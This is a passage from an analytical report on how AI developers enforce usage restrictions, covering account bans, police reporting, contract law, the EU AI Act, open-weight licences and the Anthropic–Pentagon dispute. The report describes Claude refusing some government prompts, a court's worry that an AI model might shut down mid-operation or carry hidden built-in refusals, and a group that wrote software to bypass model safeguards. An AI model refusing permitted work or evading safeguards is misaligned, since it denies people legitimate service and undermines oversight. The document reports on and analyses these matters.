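A ban can also cut users off from services other than the AI product. Google uses the same account for its AI tools, email, documents and photos. On 28 November 2026 a programmer posted a notice that Google had disabled his whole account and might delete it from October 2027. Many programmers assumed that he had broken the rules of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and some said they were afraid to use their Gemini subscriptions. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) quotes one who noted that users banned from a competitor's product lose only a coding tool, not a personal email account.

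Google's automated fraud checks had triggered the ban, which was unrelated to Antigravity, because the programmer had left the account unused for a while and then activated a gifted trial. Google restored the account the next day and called the ban a "false positive". It said that it normally responds to prohibited use of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user first and then disabling only that service. On 1 December it changed Antigravity's terms to confine the penalty to Antigravity and provide a way to appeal. Google also expanded verification by text message so that more people could unlock their accounts themselves.

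Banning a violator from all Google services may deter more people than banning them only from the service where the violation happened, because they have more to lose. But it also makes every mistaken ban more harmful, and the people most worried by it may be those with years of email in a single account. A reseller can open a new account and loses little when Google deletes it, so a narrower ban would deter the people Google most needs to deter almost as well. A wider ban is easier to justify when someone is using the other services for the same fraud.

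### When to tell the police

Both Anthropic and OpenAI report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Anthropic sent 5,005 items to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports, in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic's update for the second half mentions classifiers as well as matching against known images. Once a company has identified such material, it has little discretion over how to respond. Talk of violence requires more judgement, because the person may be planning an attack, writing a story or venting anger.

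In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting abuse found a ChatGPT account used for the "furtherance of violent activities", and the company banned it. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but did not, because it decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

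On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home, and five children and a teacher at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that the same person had a second ChatGPT account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed.

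On 26 February OpenAI announced changes to its safety rules. It said it would report the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

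One argument for reporting more users to the police is that a ban removes only one account, while the police can talk to the family, find out whether the person has weapons and learn of earlier incidents. OpenAI may have been the only organisation that knew what the attacker had typed. Another argument is that a missed attacker might kill several people, which is far worse than the unpleasant visit a wrongly reported person might face.

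OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting users to police by arguing that an unexpected police visit can be distressing. A visit can also be dangerous, for instance if officers expect an armed attacker and find a confused teenager. Reporting also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about thoughts they might not share with anyone else. If they expect the company to report them, some who need help may stop talking about violent thoughts or switch to an unmonitored model.

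As with other rare violations, false alarms would probably outnumber real threats. Suppose a looser rule leads OpenAI to report 1,000 people in a year, two of whom would otherwise commit murder. The police might prevent both murders, but they would investigate 998 people who would not have killed anyone. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what an investigation involves. A quiet check of police records and a conversation with a trained officer would harm those people far less than an armed raid.

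The Tumbler Ridge case shows a weakness in requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it to the police. An attack planned for eight months' time isn't imminent, yet the police have more time to prevent it. OpenAI could drop that requirement for specific, credible threats and keep the credibility test, which protects novelists and people who are only venting. It could also have someone trained in assessing threats read the whole conversation before anyone calls the police. It is unclear whether a report in June would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, and the case doesn't show how many similar accounts OpenAI saw in 2025 whose owners hurt nobody.

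## Whether use restrictions are legally enforceable

A developer can close a customer's account without going to court, because it controls the servers. It needs a court to get damages (money from the violator) or an injunction (an order that the violator stop doing something). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that, as of early 2025, no developer had yet tried to get either for a breach of its use restrictions.

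The contract still matters when a developer closes an account, because a customer that depends on the service may sue to get it back. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a similar dispute over legal data. Fastcase, which licenses such data, accused the start-up Alexi of using it for a generative AI product that the licence didn't allow, then ended the licence and sued. Alexi denied any breach and asked the court for an emergency order restoring the earlier arrangement. A bank that had built its customer service on one model might well ask for the same kind of order, and the developer would then have to show that it had grounds for closing the account.

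Few individuals could mount that kind of legal fight. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools. They found that 51% sent disputes to private arbitration and 47% barred class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. Most of the 86 also required users to bring disputes where the provider is based, and many capped the damages a user could win. The vast majority let the provider change the terms at any time.

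Consumers in the EU have somewhat more protection, because an unfair term in a standard contract doesn't bind them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the November 2025 terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six made users solely responsible for whether outputs met the provider's rules, at the risk of losing their accounts, although users can't see or control how the model works. The paper argues that such terms are probably unfair under EU law. If a court agreed, a developer would struggle to justify closing a consumer's account over an output the consumer hadn't asked for.

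### What a developer has to prove

To win damages for breach of contract, a developer has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke one of them, and that the breach caused a loss the court can measure. To get an injunction, the developer usually also has to show that money wouldn't repair the harm.

Agreement is easy to prove when a business signs a contract for API access. It is harder to prove with consumers, who rarely read the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe how the federal appeals court for the western United States sorts online terms into three groups. Courts enforce terms that the user had to click to accept, and don't enforce terms that are only posted somewhere on the site. The third group is terms on sign-up pages with a notice that anyone who continues is subject to them. Whether courts enforce these depends largely on how conspicuous the notice is.

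xAI lost on this point in August 2026. A Californian had brought a class action over privacy in Grok, and xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms provided. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) reports that the judge refused, because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given the user conspicuous enough notice to form a contract. The ruling concerned a clause on where to sue, but a list of prohibited uses in the same terms would have bound that user no better. A developer can fix this cheaply by making every user tick a box. Anthropic already required people to accept its terms when they created a Claude account, as Henderson and Lemley note.

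The developer also needs a contract with whoever it sues for breach. If a customer of the bookkeeping firm uses the firm's assistant to write ransomware, the developer can sue the firm for breach of contract, but generally not the customer. The firm can sue the customer if its own terms contain a matching clause.

Proving a breach is difficult where the wording is vague or the customer holds the evidence. A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a log doesn't contain, because in American civil cases each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A developer that sued the gym from the earlier example could ask who reviewed the ranking of job applicants and see the emails sent seconds later. But the developer would first need enough evidence to bring a credible claim, which the gym's log doesn't provide.

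The developer may also have no loss to recover. The gym paid for every request it sent, so the developer lost no money when the gym failed to review the ranking. The failure harmed the rejected applicants, who aren't parties to the contract. Breaches of many other restrictions also cause the developer little loss and mainly harm people who have no rights under the contract. Distillation is different, since a rival trained on the developer's outputs may take its customers, but someone would still have to calculate how many customers it lost for that reason.

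Contracts can reduce the difficulty of proving a loss. Some clauses make the customer cover the developer's costs when a third party sues, and the developer can document those costs. Newman and Sawicki found such clauses in virtually all the terms they studied. A contract can also set the damages for a breach in advance. In November 2024 the social network X set $15,000 per million posts for people who collect its posts in bulk. American courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse if it is a penalty. A reasonable estimate would be hard to make for some breaches, such as when a county official doesn't read a benefit claim properly.

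An injunction may be more useful, because anyone who disobeys it risks fines or jail for contempt of court. It could deter a banned user who keeps opening new accounts, but it would do little against an unidentified reseller or a company with no staff or property in the court's country.

### The argument that the restrictions are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley's doubts go beyond these practical problems. Their argument, which concerns American law, runs as follows:

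1. A copyright owner can forbid anyone to copy a work, including people who never signed anything, and can therefore attach conditions to permission.
2. Developers probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.
3. Use restrictions therefore have to rest on contract.
4. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while outputs and weights easily pass to others.
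5. Federal copyright law may also override a contract that gives a company control over copying which copyright law denies it.

If all five are right, a restriction has almost no force against strangers and uncertain force against customers.

The second premise, the most technical, concerns copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. The companies generally claim no ownership of what their models write. Automated training produces the weights, and their purpose is purely functional. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no person can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

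They also consider whether a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. The developer owns little of that data, and selecting "everything we could find on the internet" involves little creativity. A developer would also be reluctant to argue that its model contains its training data, because authors are suing AI companies on that basis. The software that runs a model probably does have copyright, but users can replace it with other software. No court has settled whether weights are copyrightable, so the premise that they are not is a well-supported prediction. It also might not hold abroad. The EU, for example, has a separate database right that the United States lacks.

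The fourth premise matters a great deal for distillation but hardly at all for many other violations. If a student posts 5,000 ChatGPT answers online and a company that has never used ChatGPT trains a model on them, OpenAI has no contract with that company. But the gym, the county and a fraudster with a ChatGPT account all deal directly with the developer or operator, so the rule that contracts don't bind strangers doesn't help them.

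The developer may also have a claim against some people who never agreed to its terms. American law lets a company sue an outsider who knowingly induces someone to break a contract with it, which is called tortious interference. A lab that paid a user to collect a model's answers in breach of the terms might be liable, but a lab that merely found those answers online probably wouldn't be.

Judges disagree most about the fifth premise, which lawyers call preemption. One influential decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), distinguished contracts from copyright because a contract binds only its parties, and several appeals courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York has been more willing to find contract claims preempted. In 2022 it ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius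 didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which only copyright law may do. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, since a developer that doesn't own its model's answers is trying to stop others from copying and learning from them.

A California judge went further in 2024 in a case between X and Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data. The judge held that X was using its terms to build a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. This reasoning depends on whether a contract frustrates the aims of copyright law, so it could apply even where courts follow *ProCD*.

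Henderson and Lemley think some use restrictions may be enforceable, and that narrow, specific ones, such as bans on writing malware or impersonating a real person, have the best chance in court. These bans concern what somebody does with an output rather than the copying itself, and they serve an interest unrelated to copyright. They think bans on training competing models have the worst chance, because these restrict both copying and competition. If that is right, courts are least likely to uphold the clause that developers have the strongest commercial reason to enforce.

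A March 2026 decision weakens this part of the argument. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, relying on its user agreement instead of copyright. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*, report that the judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She held that the agreement's limits on collecting data for commercial use created duties beyond those in copyright law. She also held that copyright law did not preempt the tortious interference claim, because it sought to protect the privacy Reddit had promised its users.

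The same reasoning could help a developer defend its own ban on distillation. But the judge decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had broken a contract, and other courts needn't follow her. Reddit could also point to its users' privacy and to technical barriers that Anthropic had allegedly bypassed. A developer would have a weaker case against a customer who paid for each answer and then trained a model on the answers.

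The dispute also shows why developers may be reluctant to sue. Anthropic has its own ban, but argued in this case that a website should not be able to enforce similar limits by contract. Henderson and Lemley had predicted this conflict. AI companies train on material from websites whose terms increasingly forbid it, so a company that persuades a court to enforce its own terms may help those websites win against it.

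### Lawsuits over misuse

No developer had gone to court to enforce these restrictions until July 2026, when xAI sued a Grok user in a federal court in Texas for breaking its terms of service and acceptable use policy. xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts and used misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs of children and adults into sexually explicit images (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). The police had already arrested him in South Carolina on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

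On paper, this is about as favourable a case as a developer could choose. The images would prove the breach, a court is unlikely to think that a ban on child abuse material serves a copyright owner's aims, and the defendant is in the United States. Loss is the hardest element to prove. xAI alleges that the man exposed it to legal risk and reputational damage, but puts a figure on neither. It also asks the court to declare that he broke the terms and to bar him permanently from the platform. xAI may have to prove that he accepted those terms, and a month later the California judge found that Grok's sign-up page hadn't bound another user.

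xAI's lawsuit against a Grok user may matter more for the company's other cases than for the defendant, who faces far more serious consequences in a criminal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user*, notes that xAI was also defending claims, including one in London, that test whether the developer is responsible for what Grok's users make. A ruling that the user broke xAI's rules would support its position that he is to blame, but wouldn't settle whether xAI should have built Grok differently.

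xAI says in its complaint that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. Against those numbers, a single lawsuit is an exception. Suing even one user in a hundred would mean more than 500 cases. xAI has also used its terms against someone who says she is a victim of Grok. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), it sued the influencer Ashley St. Clair for bringing her complaint about sexualised images in New York rather than where the terms require. That suit is over a clause about courts and doesn't involve any prohibited use.

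In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing Azure customers' API keys for OpenAI's models, writing software to get around the safeguards, and selling access to people who wanted harmful images. Microsoft sued under laws against hacking, circumvention of copyright protection, trademark infringement and racketeering, and for trespass and tortious interference, but not for breach of contract. The court allowed it to seize a website that the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

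These laws apply even without a contract, so Microsoft didn't have to show that anyone had agreed to its terms. They fitted the case because the group had allegedly used stolen keys. A paying customer who breaks the rules is in a different position, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using access they legitimately have for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking a website's terms isn't enough for a claim under that law. They also doubt that coaxing a model into answering a question it would normally refuse counts as hacking or as circumventing copyright protection. The US Copyright Office takes the same view on circumvention.

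If a thief uses a bank's API key to write ransomware, the developer has a strong case even without a contract. If a bank employee does it with the bank's permission, the developer has to rely on the contract or leave the matter to prosecutors.

### What a clause does under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a use restriction can have legal effects even if the developer never enforces it, because it helps determine who must comply with the AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It must assess risks, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and check that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Operators, which the Act calls deployers, have fewer duties.

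A system is high-risk largely because of its intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding claims for public benefits. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. If a developer sells a general chatbot and clearly excludes hiring, the chatbot isn't intended for hiring. An employer that adapts it to rank applicants anyway changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

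The exclusion also relieves the original developer of some work. Normally the developer would have to give the new provider the information and technical help needed to comply. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, even when every customer ignores that restriction.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow hiring uses with human review, so they can hardly claim that their terms exclude them. A developer that did exclude hiring would also have to keep its sales material consistent with that exclusion, because a brochure recommending the chatbot to recruiters would count as evidence of its intended purpose.

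The clause matters less when an operator builds its own product. A firm that uses Claude through the API to build and sell a tool for ranking applicants is the provider of that tool from the start, regardless of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic provides the underlying general-purpose model, which the Act covers under separate rules.

Once a system is officially classified as high-risk, the law requires operators to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the instructions require a recruiter to check every ranking, an employer that skips the check breaks the law as well as the contract, and a public authority can fine it. This solves part of the problem of proving loss, since the authority doesn't have to show that the developer lost money.

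As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act set its high-risk duties to apply to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Some other parts of the Act already apply, including an outright ban since February 2025 on a short list of practices, such as inferring emotions at work or in education. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* goes through the list and tells customers not to use its services for any of them. For a European employer, OpenAI's clause on inferring emotions mostly repeats the law, and the threat of a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover is likely to matter more than the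 threat of losing an account.

Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to include their usage policies in two sets of documents, one that the authorities can ask to see and one for companies that build on the model. Those companies can therefore find out what the policy prohibits before they build anything.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or adds restrictions once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence adds such restrictions for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Under the guidelines, developers can keep the exemption if they set narrow, proportionate restrictions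 on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

### Open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so it loses its strongest sanction. Its use restrictions then depend on the licence and on people's willingness to follow it.

Many popular models have no use restrictions. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a page that describes the model, but only 106 (21.2%) had a usage policy that the card or licence mentioned. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which were written for ordinary software and allow any use, applied to 61.4% of the models.

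The main model families handle restrictions differently:

| Models | Where the restrictions are | Why they may not bind a user |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM and others under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) | In the licence, which requires users to pass them on | Someone who gets a copy without the licence has agreed to nothing |
| Llama | In a usage policy that is part of Meta's licence | Official downloads require acceptance, but copies from elsewhere may not |
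| Gemma | In a separate policy that the model card mentions | A user may download the model without opening the policy |
| DeepSeek | Attached to its own licence for some models | Other models are under the MIT licence, which has no list of forbidden uses |
| Qwen | In a policy that neither the model card nor the licence mentions | The licence already permits the uses that the policy forbids |

Alibaba's use policy for Qwen has the weakest case for enforcement. A user who downloads Qwen gets a licence that grants broad rights without the policy's conditions, and sees no sign that a separate policy exists, so a court would have little reason to hold the user to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share of models with a use policy, to about 40%.

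DeepSeek's models come under different licences. Chae and colleagues report that the company put its own licence, with a list of restrictions, on models it trained directly. It released R1, one of its best-known models, under the MIT licence. Smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Llama or Qwen on R1's answers also carry the original model's licence, so anyone who downloads a Llama-based version must follow Meta's rules too.

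A restriction that binds the first user may not bind people who get the model from that user. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's licence, adapts Llama to write in Portuguese, and uploads the result under the MIT licence. Ben downloads her version and uses it for fraud. Ana has broken her contract with Meta, but Meta can't sue Ben for breach because he never agreed to its licence. If Meta owned a copyright in the weights, it could sue him for copying them without permission, even though Ana had offered them under the MIT licence. If Henderson and Lemley are right that Meta owns no such copyright, it has a claim only against Ana, who may have been careless but has harmed nobody.

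This kind of loss seems to be common. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When models passed into applications, restrictive clauses disappeared in 35.5% of cases because the application had a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a similar drift from restrictive commercial licences towards more open ones as people adapted each other's models, often in breach of the original terms.

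The 35.5% includes lost bans on commercial use and lost requirements to share improvements, so it doesn't measure how often bans on harmful use disappear. Also, a programmer who puts the MIT licence on an application may mean it to cover only their own code, not the model that the code downloads. Whatever the programmer meant, the next user may see a permissive licence and not check for other restrictions.

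Public authorities have brought the lawsuits over harmful use of open models. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open image models to make fake nude pictures of real people. The claim relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a licence. The developers of image models such as Stable Diffusion, whose licence forbids harassment and exploitation, had brought no such case when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

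Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures, rather than companies' terms, decide which uses to forbid. A law also binds people who never agreed to the terms, and voters have some say in it. But a US law can't forbid everything a contract can, because the Constitution protects much hateful and false speech that a developer may want to prohibit.

California combines the two in its AI Transparency Act. Developers must build in hidden markers that identify AI-generated content, and their licences must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add them. A developer that learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on who owns a copyright in the weights. But the developer first has to learn of the removal, and it has no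 logs to check for a downloaded model.

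## Restrictions on military and intelligence customers

A military customer can keep its use of a model secret, run it on networks the developer can't reach, and refuse terms ordinary customers must accept. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 test how effective restrictions are under those conditions. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli military's cloud services after journalists reported mass surveillance. Anthropic lost its business with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, after refusing to drop two prohibitions. OpenAI reached an agreement with the same department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

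| | Microsoft and Israel | Anthropic and the US | OpenAI and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | No mass surveillance of civilians | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| What the company could see | Its own business records, but not the customer's files | No prompts and no risk scores | Results from its own classifiers, according to OpenAI |
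| How a breach would come to light | Journalists with inside sources | A leak, or a conversation with a contractor | Classifiers, cleared staff or a leak |
| Who had leverage | Microsoft could switch services off, but the military could move its data | The government, which had other suppliers and could punish the company | OpenAI could end the contract, at the risk of similar punishment |

Developers negotiate separate terms with governments, so their public usage policies are a poor guide to what military and intelligence customers may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy that covered Anthropic's military work in January 2026. That policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.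 Much of what outsiders know about these terms comes from that lawsuit, though OpenAI has published extracts from its own contract.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

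Microsoft had already announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, while acknowledging that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. Smith said the review was still in progress.

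The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and didn't open the customer's files. Such records can show that a military unit is renting an enormous amount of storage, but not whether the files are phone calls or satellite images. The journalists had sources who knew what the files were. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reporting drew on sources with information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

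The breach therefore became public because insiders talked to reporters. That could happen again, but companies can't rely on it, and a programme known to a dozen officers is much less likely to leak than one that needs a commercial data centre and engineers from two organisations. Nobody knows how many similar breaches have stayed secret.

Microsoft did not disable the services until seven weeks after the first Guardian article. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the archive, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of that article, apparently intending to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision did no damage to the military's operational capabilities. Officials have an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because the customer had seven weeks to prepare and another supplier to go to.

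The restriction ended Microsoft's involvement in a use it had promised not to support, and it probably caused the unit some expense and trouble. Microsoft needed nobody's permission because it controlled the servers and Israel had no obvious way to punish it. An American company in a dispute with the American government is in a weaker position.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

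Anthropic could enforce the two prohibitions only through the contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found it undisputed that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an analyst had Claude Gov sort a million Americans' messages by political opinion, the monitor might record a very high score, but Anthropic would never learn of it. The scores could still help a government investigator who had access to them and a reason to look.

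In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months.

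On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military procurement, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

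Anthropic's only leverage was that it could refuse to sell, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to one of them. The government could do far more damage to Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. An injunction in March limited the immediate effects, but the risk of losing that much revenue explains why a supplier might give in over a contract that it could easily afford to lose.

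A developer with no logs can learn about a possible breach only by asking someone, and the dispute also made asking riskier. During an overseas military operation, an Anthropic executive commented to a software contractor about Claude's use in the operation. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael treated this as an aggravating factor because Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

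### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled against it, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
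| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Much the same, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on business with contractors | Upheld the exclusion from the Department's supply chain |

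The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company with a top secret facility clearance is plainly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary". The courts also read the facts differently. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In Lin's court, it offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model before delivering it. Lin noted that the Department tests every new model before use, and that officials had kept negotiating with a company they called hostile. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

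The appeals court majority gave more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. It reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the argument over the overseas operation left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

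This reasoning conflates Anthropic's contract terms with Claude's behavior, which the record treats as separate. The prohibitions that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, and deleting them would not have changed how Claude behaved. The refusals came from the model's training and safeguards. In the one incident that Lin discusses, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The majority does have a reasonable point about trust. A customer can't test a model on every situation it will meet in a war, so it relies partly on the supplier's good faith, and a public dispute over the model's uses may weaken that trust. But a supplier that wanted to plant a hidden refusal would be unlikely to state its objections in the contract first.

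Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't reach the free speech question. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The statute gives her position some support. Its definition starts with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and a term that a supplier openly proposes in a negotiation resembles neither. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own statements describe different threats. The trade association CCIA, which had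 backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now can't be sure what counts as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, which is a small number to forecast from. For now, Claude remains excluded from the Department's systems and from contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's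 dealings with other agencies and its unrelated business with those contractors.

Neither ruling gives a developer the right to have its restrictions accepted. Lin wrote that the Department may choose whatever AI vendor it likes, but she forbade it to punish a vendor for speaking out. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but saw no link between that advocacy and the exclusion. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer may campaign for limits on military AI and still lose all its military business, including subcontracts, for writing the same limits into a contract.

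The majority's reasoning could also discourage developers from making restrictions enforceable. Lin treated Anthropic's lack of control over deployed models as evidence that it posed no special danger, but the appeals court treated restrictions built into the model as a source of danger. A developer that can block a forbidden use can also block a permitted one, by mistake or on purpose, so better enforcement makes it look more like the risk the majority described.

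### Whether OpenAI's limits are more enforceable

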